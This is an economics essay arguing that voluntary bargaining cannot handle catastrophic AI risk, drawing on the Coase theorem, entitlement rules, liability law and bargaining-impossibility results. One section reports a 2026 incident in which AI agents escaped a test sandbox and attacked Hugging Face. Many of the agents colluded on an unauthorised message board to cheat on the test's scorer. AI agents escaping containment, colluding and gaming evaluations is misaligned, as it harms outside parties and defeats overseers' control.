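# Why Coasean Bargaining Cannot Resolve the Externality of Catastrophic AI Risk

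## The Coase theorem and the conditions it needs

Coasean bargaining, named after the British economist Ronald Coase, is voluntary negotiation in which one side pays the other to change a harmful activity or to put up with it. The Coase theorem, which other economists derived from his work, is the claim that if rights are clear, everyone has full information and bargaining costs nothing, the people on both sides of a harm will reach an efficient outcome by themselves, whoever holds the legal right at the start. An outcome is efficient when no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

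The harms in question are externalities, which are costs or benefits that an activity brings to people who had no part in the decision and no payment for it. Factory smoke is the textbook case. The owner pays for coal and wages but not for the damage to the neighbours, so the factory smokes more than it would if the owner bore every cost. The standard remedy, given by the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), was for the state to tax the harmful activity until the owner's costs matched society's, but Coase thought this too hasty.

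### Catastrophic AI risk as an externality

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system, through accident, misuse or loss of control, causes mass death or human extinction. The companies that build the most advanced systems collect the revenue, but a catastrophe would mostly harm people who have no contract with them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likened many potential AI harms to pollution and tobacco for this reason, and added that firms tend to spend too little on prevention when the consequences arrive long after the decision. The report inferred this from economic theory and other industries because direct studies of AI companies' safety spending were lacking. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also counts loss of control and severe misuse among the costs of AI that market prices leave out.

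*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who identified the public as the most vulnerable group but, for most risks, gave primary responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies. In aviation and medicine, too, the people most at risk are not those primarily responsible for managing it, but mandatory standards and liability law do much to make the responsible parties protect them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some practices legal duties.

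The comparison with smoke is imperfect because extinction would kill the developers too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats this as the main difference between a race to build human-level AI and the usual externality model, in which third parties bear all the harm. But the developers' share of the harm is too small to give them enough reason to be careful. Suppose that 10 million people have a stake in a company, counting staff, families and every small saver whose pension fund owns its shares. That is one in 800 of the world's 8 billion people. A company that acted perfectly in the interests of those 10 million, and of nobody else, would weigh only 1/800 of the deaths.

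### Coase's argument

Coase came to the subject in the 1950s while studying how the US government allotted broadcasting frequencies. He needed to show that a market in frequencies could handle interference between stations, and he used an 1879 English court case in which vibrations from a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor in his consulting room. Medema (2024), in *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?*, a history of the theorem's origins, reproduces the arithmetic from Coase's 1959 article. Suppose the doctor would lose $200 by working elsewhere and the confectioner would lose $100 by stopping his machinery. If the doctor has the right to quiet, the confectioner will offer at most $100 for permission to run it, the doctor will refuse, and the machinery stops. If the confectioner has the right to make noise, the doctor will pay him between $100 and $200 to stop, so the machinery stops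 in this case too.

Economists at the University of Chicago, whose law school published the article, thought this was a mistake. Coase defended his argument one evening at the editor's house. George Stigler, who was there, later described a vote that went from twenty to one against Coase to unanimous support, but nobody actually voted. The editor then urged Coase to set out the argument at length.

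In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) observed that economists saw A harming B and asked how to restrain A. He argued that the problem is reciprocal, because protecting B harms A. Quiet for a doctor means fewer sweets from the confectioner next door, and clean water for fish means less of whatever the polluting factory makes. The question is which harm is more serious. A safeguard that delays a useful AI system also harms people, if only the customers who wait. Comparing these harms does not settle who is to blame or who should pay.

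In his main example, a rancher and a farmer have neighbouring land with no fence between them. One steer destroys a ton of crops a year, two destroy three tons, three destroy six and four destroy ten, and a ton sells for $1. The third steer therefore adds $3 of damage. If the rancher is liable, he will add it only if it earns him more than $3 after his other costs. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep it away, so he gives up $3 by adding it. Giving up $3 costs him as much as paying $3, so the herd is the same size under either rule.

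Sometimes the victim should give way. Coase imagined a strip of land that earns a farmer $2 a year, next to a herd that does $3 of damage to it. If the rancher is liable, both men gain when he pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the strip unplanted. Moving out of the way is often the cheaper solution in disputes between neighbours. Nobody can move out of the way of extinction, so the bargaining has to be about what the AI developer does.

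### Two claims under one name

Stigler gave the Coase theorem its name in the 1966 edition of his textbook *The Theory of Price*, where he stated it as the proposition that "under perfect competition private and social costs will be equal". Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, collects many later wordings, some of them contradictory, and separates two claims that most of them combine. The efficiency claim is that bargaining reaches an efficient outcome from any starting assignment of rights. The invariance claim is that bargaining also reaches the same outcome, such as the same herd size or level of safety, whoever starts with the right.

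The second claim requires stronger conditions. A poor town beside a factory may refuse any price the factory can offer if the town owns the right to clean air. If the factory instead owns the right to pollute, the town may be unable to raise the money to buy that right. The air is clean in the first case and dirty in the second, yet both outcomes can be efficient in the economist's sense, because neither leaves a further trade that both sides would accept.

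Coase valued the theorem less than his admirers did. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) called it "infamous" and described it as a "stepping stone" to the study of economies with positive transaction costs. He said that government action might well do better than private negotiation in such economies. Anyone who cites him in support of leaving AI risk to private deals has to address that passage.

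### The proof

Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021), in *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem*, give a short proof of the theorem, following a standard graduate textbook. The proof has two parties, here a developer and the public. The developer values an amount *h* of risky activity at D(*h*) dollars, and the public values it at P(*h*) dollars, where P falls as *h* rises. Each party's welfare is this value plus the money it holds. Economists call such preferences quasilinear, and they imply that a dollar is worth the same to a party before and after the deal.

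Left alone, the developer picks the level *h*₁ that maximizes D(*h*). The efficient level, *h*₀, maximizes the joint total D(*h*) + P(*h*). It is lower than *h*₁ because the joint total includes the public's losses.

Suppose first that the public has a right to be free of the activity. It can offer to permit some level *h* in return for a payment T. Without a deal the developer gets D(0), so it will agree as long as D(*h*) − T is at least D(0). The most the public can charge is therefore T = D(*h*) − D(0), which leaves the public with

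P(*h*) + T = P(*h*) + D(*h*) − D(0).

Since D(0) is fixed, the public does best by choosing *h*₀, the level of *h* that maximises P(*h*) + D(*h*).

Now give the right to the developer. Without a deal it will run the activity at *h*₁, and the public must pay it some amount S to come down to *h*. The developer will agree if D(*h*) + S is at least D(*h*₁), so the least the public can pay is S = D(*h*₁) − D(*h*). That leaves the public with

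P(*h*) − S = P(*h*) + D(*h*) − D(*h*₁).

Only the constant at the end has changed, so the best choice is again *h*₀. The payment drops out because one side loses exactly what the other gains. The payment determines how the two sides divide the surplus, the total gain from the deal, but not how much risky activity takes place. If the developer made the offers instead of the public, it would keep the surplus but still choose *h*₀.

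### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that both sides are rational and treats "the public" as one person who can consent, pay and sign. Between them, Deryugina et al. and Medema list further conditions, each of which supports a particular step in the proof.

1. Defined rights. The amounts D(0) and D(*h*₁) are what the developer gets if talks fail, and neither side can know which of them applies until the law has said who may do what.
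2. Full information. To name the right price the public has to know the developer's valuation. A party that can hide its valuation can bluff, and a bluff can sink a deal that would have benefited both sides.
3. No bargaining costs. When a deal costs more to arrange than it would yield, the parties stay where the law put them. Smaller costs also do damage: if each further reduction in *h* takes more negotiation, the talks stop short of *h*₀.
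4. Enforceable contracts. A developer that has taken money to reduce its activity could later increase it again, and nobody would pay without a court or some substitute to prevent this.
5. A closed set of parties. Newcomers must be unable to acquire a right to do harm simply by turning up.
6. No wealth effects. The payment must not alter how much either side values the activity, and each side must be able to pay what its valuation implies. The invariance claim leans hardest on this condition. Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, credits the economist Leonid Hurwicz with the proof that invariance depends on quasilinear preferences.

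The fifth and least obvious condition is that the people who could demand payment for stopping a nuisance must form what economists call a closed class, which newcomers cannot freely enter. If entry is free, each payment to stop one nuisance attracts another. People raised this problem with Coase before his first article was in print. David Cavers, a Harvard law professor, warned him that someone with a right to commit a nuisance could threaten one merely to extract money, and the editor in Chicago imagined an industry that produced vibrations to collect payments for stopping. Land around an airport avoids the problem because all of it already has owners, and a newcomer can enter only by buying out one of them.

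How much the list damages the theorem depends on what counts as a transaction cost, a term Coase never defined precisely. If it covers only meetings, lawyers and paperwork, the theorem is false, because bluffing can prevent a deal even when those are free. If it also covers the cost of getting information and defining rights, the theorem is true, but critics complain that it is true by definition. Medema takes the broader reading and replies that every provable theorem is a tautology in that sense. He would use the Coase theorem only as a benchmark, since no actual policy problem meets its assumptions.

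That interpretation seems right, so the case against Coasean bargaining over catastrophic AI risk depends on how badly each condition fails and whether anything could repair it. Listing frictions does not refute the theorem, because the theorem already assumes there are none. Showing that the conditions fail is not enough either, since they fail everywhere and people still bargain over externalities. Deryugina and colleagues collected environmental cases and found that most of the substantial ones involved more than two parties, though they could not tell whether the results were efficient or only better than before.

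### A safety measure that costs $10 billion

A stylised example makes those failures easier to measure. Suppose a safety measure would cost a developer $10 billion and cut the chance of everyone's death by 1 in 100,000. To compare that benefit with the cost, economists would generally use the value of a statistical life, which puts a monetary value on small changes in the risk of dying. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a question-and-answer page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains the term with 100,000 people who would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. One fewer of them would be expected to die, and together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life in this example. It does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death, and it may not apply to a risk that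 everybody shares.

The example uses $1 million per statistical life, well below the agency's default of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, because most of the world is much poorer than the United States. At that value, a 1 in 100,000 reduction in the risk of death is worth $10 to each person. Across 8 billion people, the total is $80 billion, which is $70 billion more than the measure costs.

The developer would not install the measure on its own initiative. Even if it acted on behalf of all 10 million people with a stake in the company, the measure would be worth $100 million to them, a hundredth of its cost.

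If bargaining is costless, the developer installs the safety measure whichever side holds the rights, and the assignment of rights affects only how much each side pays or receives. If the public has a right to be free of the risk, the developer needs its permission to leave the measure out. Doing so would save the developer $10 billion, so it would offer at most $1.25 a person. People want $10 each, so they refuse, and the developer installs the measure at its own expense. If the developer instead has a right to impose the risk, it will install the measure for any sum above $10 billion, and the public would pay up to $80 billion. At $5 a person, the developer receives $40 billion and clears $30 billion after costs, while the public pays $40 billion for something it values at $80 billion.

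Bargaining under the theorem leads to the efficient outcome, which is not always the safer one. If the measure cost $100 billion, or $12.50 a head, a developer that needed the public's permission to omit it could buy that permission for between $10 and $12.50 each. A developer that needed no permission would turn down the public's best offer of $80 billion. In either case the measure would not be adopted, and everyone would live with the extra risk.

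### From two neighbours to everyone

Coase's examples have two parties, but he knew that bargaining might fail when there were many more. In the 1959 article he wrote that dealings between large numbers of people might be so slow and difficult as to make a transfer of rights "a practical impossibility". Medema thinks Coase added this caution late, prompted by a letter from the economist Duncan Black, who had warned that bargaining within groups becomes hopelessly complicated. A year later Coase returned to smoke, economists' favorite example. He wrote that government regulation could well improve matters there, because smoke may affect a vast number of people in all kinds of occupations and the cost of handling it through the market may be high. He added his usual reservation that every solution has costs, including regulation. Even the smoke of a very large city, which Coase thought bargaining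 might handle badly, reaches only a small fraction of the world's 8 billion people.

Coase also listed what makes a market transaction costly: finding out whom to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. Before anyone could bargain over the $10 billion measure, somebody would have to settle whether developers may impose the risk or the public has a right to be free of it. If the public held the right, the developer would need the consent of 8 billion people to leave the measure out. If the developer held it, those 8 billion people would have to raise at least $10 billion, each knowing that the measure protects people who pay nothing just as well as people who pay. In both cases the parties would have to reach one another, understand what was for sale and agree on a price for a small chance of everyone's death. Somebody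 would have to speak for people not yet born, and the compensation would have to be worth something even if the catastrophe came. The contract would also have to bind every rival developer, including companies not yet founded, because one that stayed outside could bring back the danger that the others had been paid to remove.

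## Whether developers may impose risk or the public has a right to safety

Bargaining has to start from an entitlement, a legal right that one side holds before anyone offers money, and only the law can supply it. In the case of the doctor and the confectioner, Coase wrote, the court had to decide "who has the legal right to do what" before the two men could trade. Campbell and Klaes (2016), in *What Did Ronald Coase Know about the Law of Tort?*, accept a legal historian's criticism that the judges never compared the value of the two men's work. The judges asked whether the confectioner had gained a right to make noise by making it for many years, decided that he had not, and ordered him to stop. Both men then knew who would have to pay whom. No court or legislature has given as clear an answer about exposure to catastrophic AI risk.

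### Property rules, liability rules and inalienability

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) say that the law decides which side of any such conflict holds the entitlement and how to protect it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it by paying a price that a court or another public body sets. If the entitlement is inalienable, the holder may not sell it.

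Either the developer or the public can hold an entitlement under the first two forms of protection, which makes four possible rules, and inalienability adds a fifth. The table applies all five rules to the safety measure that would cost a developer $10 billion and is worth $10 to each of 8 billion people.

| Rule | Who may stop whom | Who pays | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public's right, property rule | Any person may stop the developer from leaving the measure out | The developer, for permission | Each person |
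| Public's right, liability rule | Nobody may stop a developer that pays damages | The developer | A court or agency |
| Developer's right, property rule | Nobody may stop the developer without its agreement | The public | The developer |
| Developer's right, liability rule | The public may compel the developer to install the measure | The public | A court or agency |
| Inalienable public right | The state stops the developer, even if people would consent | The developer, for the measure itself | Nobody, because no sale is lawful |

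Coase's examples use property rules, because the two sides set their own prices. A liability rule replaces the negotiated price with an official one, so the outcome depends on how accurate the official figure is. Omitting the safety measure saves the developer $10 billion, or $1.25 for each person alive. If a court put the harm at its true value of $10 per person, the developer would install the measure. If the court put it at $1, the developer would omit the measure, pay $8 billion in damages and keep $2 billion, while people would lose something they valued at $80 billion.

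Under the fourth rule, which legal writers had mostly overlooked, the victims may stop the activity if they compensate the person carrying it on. Here the public could force the measure on the developer by paying $1.25 each. Calabresi and Melamed thought courts were badly suited to dividing such a bill among many beneficiaries and expected legislatures to do it through taxes, but no legislature can tax the whole world.

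Their grounds for inalienability fit AI risk rather well. They argued that a ban on sales makes sense when a sale would injure third parties and nobody can measure the injury objectively. One of their examples was environmental damage that later generations could not reverse. Someone who sold consent to a risk of extinction would also be selling their neighbours' safety. But if that argument succeeds, the right to safety cannot be sold, and developers and the public have nothing to bargain over.

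Calabresi and Melamed also argued that a lawmaker who does not know which side can avoid the harm more cheaply should put the cost on whoever can best compare the activity's benefits with its dangers. For an AI system that is surely the developer, which knows more about it than any outsider, so this test favours a public right to safety. If it is also unclear who can best make that comparison, the cost should go to the side that could most easily correct a mistaken assignment by buying the other out. That test gives little help here, since a developer would have to buy out billions of people or billions of people would have to buy out a developer. Where trade is expensive in both directions, Calabresi and Melamed expected the law to turn to liability rules, so their framework leads away from bargaining over AI risk.

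### What the law gave each side in late 2026

ABC News reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) that Congress had stopped short of regulating AI by November 2026. Calabresi and Melamed wrote that when the law leaves a loss where it falls, the state has given the injurer an entitlement to be free of liability. On that view, even without regulation, US law already gave developers a right to impose the risk, at least until it caused harm. They might then owe damages, but how much and to whom was unsettled.

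Negligence is the main route to those damages. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused actual harm, and US courts are generally reluctant to treat risk itself as the harm. In Metro-North v. Buckley (1997), a railway worker had breathed asbestos dust for about an hour a day over three years but had no symptoms. The Supreme Court, applying the federal law on railway injuries, refused him both damages for his fear of cancer and a lump sum for future check-ups. Some states do make defendants pay for medical monitoring after a toxic exposure, but this covers only the tests and does not compensate people for the risk. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm does not by itself entitle anyone to claim damages in federal court, though a person at risk may still seek an order to stop the conduct if the harm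 is sufficiently imminent and substantial.

Newer statutes regulate developers directly. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. A single incident counts as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, so the statute covers disasters much smaller than mass death or extinction.

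New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans, incident reports and enforcement by the state's attorney general. The European Union's AI Act requires more of companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. They must test the models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

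These statutes do not give individuals a right they could sell to a developer. A Californian cannot accept $10 to excuse a developer from publishing its framework, because the developer owes that duty to the state. SB 53 lets employees sue if a company punishes them for reporting a danger, but this protects their jobs without reducing their exposure to the model's risks.

Under negligence law, people routinely sign away claims before a parachute jump, and a developer could in principle pay someone for a similar release. But courts often refuse to enforce releases that offend the public interest, and a valid release would bind only the person who signed it. That person would give up a claim to money after an injury, but would never have had the power to stop the developer beforehand.

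Some legislators would move the entitlement further towards developers. Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for mass casualties and very large property losses if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was merely careless would then owe nothing for such losses, and people who wanted more care would have to pay for it. Proposals to strengthen liability would move the entitlement towards the public.

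### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but found a previously unknown flaw in it and reached the internet.

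Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' conduct for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had agreed only to an inquiry into the agents' behaviour, so the investigators did not judge the company's safeguards.

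Hugging Face had no part in the test, but the test harmed it anyway. Its legal position was still far better than the general public's, because computer-crime law forbids outsiders to enter its servers without permission. This is a property rule backed by criminal penalties. Calabresi and Melamed argued that the law treats a thief more harshly than a careless driver because the thief knows whom he will rob and could have made an offer, while the driver does not know whom he will injure, if anyone. OpenAI was in the driver's position, since it had chosen to run a dangerous test but had not chosen a victim. Even a company that had a clear right and was easy to contact therefore received no offer in advance.

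SB 53 did not help much either. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require that a death, an injury or a catastrophe has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. KQED found that the law did not oblige OpenAI to report the break-in.

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court for unfair competition and public nuisance, as Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The suit alleges that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per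 violation. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the conduct, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company had identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The California Attorney General's Office said in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves", which is a claim about who holds the entitlement. If the court agrees, OpenAI must pay for safety. If it finds the conduct lawful, people who want protection will have to pay for it themselves or persuade a legislature to act.

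Even if California won, nobody would gain a right they could sell. A public nuisance is a wrong to the community, and under Californian law a private person can sue over one only if they have suffered a special injury. Bonta could strike a kind of bargain by settling with OpenAI, but he would be doing so as an elected official, on behalf of only the state's roughly 39 million residents.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In November, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models. They warned of a permanent loss of control over AI, but private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they have lost money or property.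 According to ABC News, the groups claimed that AI threats had forced them to divert resources from other planned work.

Until courts decide such cases, each side has to guess what it would get without a deal. Uncertainty alone need not prevent agreement. Suppose that the public could act as one person and both sides thought a court equally likely to rule either way. If the public won, the developer would install the $10 billion measure at its own expense. If the developer won, the public would pay it the $10 billion. Each side would expect to bear $5 billion on average, so they could split the cost now and save the legal fees. But suppose instead that each side gave itself an 80% chance of winning. Each would then expect to bear only $2 billion, so the developer would want at least $8 billion from the public, and the public would offer at most $2 billion. They would go to court unless their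 combined legal fees exceeded the $6 billion gap.

### Why it matters who starts with the right

Contrary to the invariance claim, even a clear ruling could determine whether developers adopt the safety measure, as well as who pays for it, because what people will pay or accept depends on what they already have.

Wealth is one reason, as in the case of the poor town beside the factory. Calabresi and Melamed add that the right is itself a form of wealth. A rule that lets one neighbour make noise makes that neighbour richer, and the one who must buy silence poorer, than the opposite rule would. Assigning a right to safety would shift wealth in the same way, on a much larger scale. For someone living on $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, a $10 contribution is more than three days' income. That person might be able to afford only a few cents for the measure, yet refuse to sell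 a right to it for less than $10.

Economists call the first figure willingness to pay and the second willingness to accept. Suppose they average $1 and $10 per person worldwide. If developers hold the right, the public can raise at most $8 billion, which is too little to get the measure installed. If the public holds the right, it requires $80 billion for permission to omit the measure, so the developer installs it instead. Both outcomes are efficient, so the legal assignment of the right in effect determines the level of safety.

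The two figures can also differ for reasons unrelated to poverty. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to half of a class of 44 Cornell students and let them trade. Chance decided who got a mug, so about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands, but only one to four did in each of four rounds. The median owner wanted $5.25, roughly twice what the median buyer would pay. Psychologists and economists call this the endowment effect, in which people demand more for a thing once they own it. The finding is disputed. When Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) gave their subjects practice and anonymity, the gap for mugs disappeared.

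Michael Hanemann (1991) showed that when a good has no close substitute, standard economic theory allows a very large gap between what people would pay for it and what they would accept to give it up, without any psychological assumptions. Staying alive has no substitute, so the case for a gap over safety does not depend on experiments with mugs, which have many. For a large enough risk, some people might refuse any finite payment.

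### Bargaining without property rights

A defender of Coasean bargaining can reply that the missing entitlement matters less than this implies, because a contract can replace it. Bar-Gill and Engel (2015) tested that idea in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*. Suppose only the first of two people values a good. If the first person has it but the law lets the second take it, the first will pay for a promise not to. If the second person has it, the first could take it, but the second could take it back, so they still do better to sign a contract. They need the law only to enforce that contract. By the same reasoning, the public could do without a right to safety if it could pay a developer for a binding promise to be careful.

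Bar-Gill and Engel paired people anonymously to bargain over a good. Both players knew what the good was worth to each of them, and the one who valued it less made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The experiment compared three situations. In the first, the player who valued the good less owned it and could sell it. In the second, the other player had it, but the rules did not protect it from being taken. In the third, the good was destroyed unless the two agreed. In theory, every pair should have made a deal. About 75% did, and neither the rate of agreement nor the price differed significantly between the three situations.

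Further versions barely changed this. Calling the taking "stealing" made no discernible difference. When the first possessor had to earn the good by working for it, agreement became slightly less likely, though the evidence was weak. When the experimenters combined the two changes, takers asked for less but still demanded more than half of the good's value.

This is good evidence that two people with an enforceable contract can do about as well without property rights as with them. It is less encouraging about catastrophe, because a quarter of the pairs failed even though bargaining was free and neither side could hide its valuation. In the third situation, every failure destroyed the good. The takers' share is also a concern, because a developer with no duty to be careful could charge for not creating a danger, which is close to the extortion that Cavers warned Coase about.

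The design also left out much of what makes AI risk hard to bargain over. The experimenters assigned each player a cash value for the good, so poverty could not lower an offer as it would if people really had to buy safety. A contract, unlike a property right, binds only those who sign it. Bar-Gill and Engel note that in a larger society the person who values the good most would need a contract with every other person who might take it. Similarly, the public would need one with every developer able to create the danger. If there were ten such developers and each negotiation had an independent 75% chance of success, the chance that all ten would succeed would be only about 6%. That calculation also treats the public as a single player able to decide and pay, when it consists of 8 billion people.

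## Holdouts and hidden valuations when everyone must consent

Suppose the law gives each of those 8 billion people a right to be free of the risk, so a developer needs everyone's consent to impose it. People would rightly refuse to let the developer omit the $10 billion safety measure, so bargaining faces a harder test when a project ought to go ahead. A useful AI system might earn its developer $100 billion, or $12.50 for each person alive, and expose everyone to a risk that each person would accept for $10. A completed deal would create a surplus of $20 billion.

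The developer gains nothing unless everyone signs. The last person to sign could therefore demand most of the $20 billion, and anyone who delays for that reason is a holdout. Others might refuse because the payment would not make up for how much the risk troubles them. The developer cannot tell the two kinds of refusal apart, but they need different remedies. Better contracts can, in theory, deal with holdouts, but they help much less with valuations that nobody else can observe.

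### Holding out when everyone knows the numbers

Strategic holdout can occur even when everyone knows what the land is worth to everyone else. *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) models a buyer who negotiates with landowners one after another under this condition. Each negotiation splits the remaining gain evenly, and each sale is final.

Suppose that instead of landowners, the developer needs consent from two people who would each accept a risk for $10, and that the project would earn the developer $25. Once the first person has signed, the developer cannot recover that payment, so it doesn't affect the talks with the second, which concern only the $25 of revenue and the second person's $10 cost. The second person gets $10 plus half of the remaining $15, or $17.50. That leaves $7.50 for the first person, who wants at least $10. The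 developer foresees this and never opens negotiations, even though the project would have benefited all three.

The problem grows quickly with the number of people who must consent. If *n* people each need R dollars to cover their losses, and no consent is useful without all the others, the project has to earn at least (2ⁿ − 1)R before the developer will begin. With ten people at $10 each, it has to earn at least $10,230, even though $100 would cover everyone's losses.

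Miceli and Segerson also found that the last person to negotiate loses the advantage if the developer can cancel the earlier deals when a later one fails, or can buy options that it need not exercise. Everyone then gets an equal share of the surplus, and the project goes ahead. In the two-person case, each person receives $11.67 and the developer keeps $1.67. Among 8 billion people, however, an equal split of the $20 billion surplus would leave the developer with about $2.50. The deal would be possible in principle, but the cost of a single phone call could make it not worth arranging.

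### Hidden valuations between two parties

Contracts of this kind assume that the developer knows what each person would accept. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information can defeat bargaining even between one buyer and one seller. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give a short proof and set out the conditions:

1. Each side knows its own valuation but not the other's.
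2. The two valuations are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a known range.
3. The ranges overlap, so a deal might benefit both sides but neither can be sure of it.
4. Both sides care only about their average gain, and either can walk away.
5. Nobody outside the deal subsidises it.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can produce a deal in every case where one would be worthwhile, because each side can gain by misstating what the deal is worth to it. To make honesty the best policy for both sides, a procedure has to give each of them the whole gain from the deal. The deal produces that gain only once, so the procedure runs a deficit. It could charge both sides for taking part, but no more than the person with the least to gain would be willing to pay, and charges that low never cover the deficit.

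Suppose that a person's cost of consenting and a developer's gain could each be anything from $0 to $10, with every amount equally likely. No procedure can do better on average than having both sides name a price at the same moment and split the difference if the developer's offer is higher. A person whose cost is $3 will ask for $4.50. A developer that would gain $5 will offer $4.17, so they make no deal, even though one would have given them $2 to share. Over all possible pairs, private information wastes 16% of the available surplus.

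Ordinary markets avoid most of this loss. As Ausubel and colleagues explain, with *m* buyers and *m* sellers the inefficiency shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*², because a seller who asks too much loses the customer to another seller. When a project needs everyone's consent, no seller can replace another.

McKelvey and Page (2002), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, extended the theorem to things that vary in quantity, such as pollution. For the preferences they studied, even the most efficient result that any procedure can reach is biased towards the status quo, and so towards whoever holds the right. Even if the public could bargain as one person, hidden valuations would therefore lead to too little risky activity when the public held the right and too much when the developer held it. This is a further reason to doubt the invariance claim, and it does not depend on poverty or on attachment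 to what one already owns.

### Why larger groups do worse

*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) considers a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose from a yes. It proves that if these values are independent, then under very mild conditions the probability that the group agrees to an efficient proposal goes to zero as the group grows. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, had studied a firm that wants to build a polluting plant and must compensate residents, each of whom can veto it. There too, the probability that an efficient plant is approved goes to zero as the number of residents grows. An AI developer that needs everyone's consent is in the same position as Rob's firm.

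Suppose, for example, that consent costs each person either $1 or $3, with equal probability, and that the project is worth $2.50 per person to the developer. In a large group, the average cost is almost surely close to $2, so the project should go ahead, leaving a surplus of about 50 cents per person to share.

The developer cannot see who has which cost. If it offers everyone $1, about half of them will refuse. If it offers everyone $3, it will pay out more than the project earns. It could instead ask people their costs and pay what they report. Someone whose true cost is $1 would then make $2 by reporting $3, as long as the false report did not stop the project. With 100 people, the project is worthwhile if no more than 75 of them have the higher cost, so one person's report decides the outcome only if exactly 75 of the other 99 report $3. If the others are honest, the chance of that is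 about 1 in 10 million. Because lying carries so little risk, everyone reports $3 and the deal fails.

A cleverer procedure could discourage lying by making each report of $3 lower the chance that the project goes ahead. Let *q*₁ be the chance that it goes ahead when a given person reports $1, and *q*₃ the chance when the same person reports $3. A person whose cost is $3 must expect to receive at least 3*q*₃, or they will use their veto. A person whose cost is $1 could therefore report $3 and expect a profit of at least 2*q*₃. They will report honestly only if they expect at least as much profit from doing so, which requires an expected payment of at least *q*₁ + 2*q*₃.

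Since the two costs are equally likely, the developer expects to pay (*q*₁ + 5*q*₃)/2 for each person and to earn 2.5(*q*₁ + *q*₃)/2. It breaks even only if

*q*₁ + 5*q*₃ ≤ 2.5(*q*₁ + *q*₃), which simplifies to *q*₃ ≤ 0.6*q*₁.

One person claiming a high cost must therefore cut the project's chance of going ahead by at least 40%. Each person can have that much influence in a group of two, but nobody can in a large group unless the project hardly ever goes ahead anyway. The table gives the best results any voluntary procedure could achieve in this example.

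| Size of group | Chance that the project is worthwhile | Highest possible chance of an efficient agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 94% | 71% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 1.6% |

With 8 billion people, the last figure would be practically zero. The world would stay safe but go without the system. Someone who fears extinction may be content with that outcome, but it amounts to a ban, which a legislature could have passed without any bargaining.

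The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply when two parties both know for certain that a deal would be worthwhile, because a fixed price will then suit them both. Large groups cannot rely on such certainty. Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which everyone knows that agreement would be efficient, yet the probability of reaching it goes to zero as the group grows.

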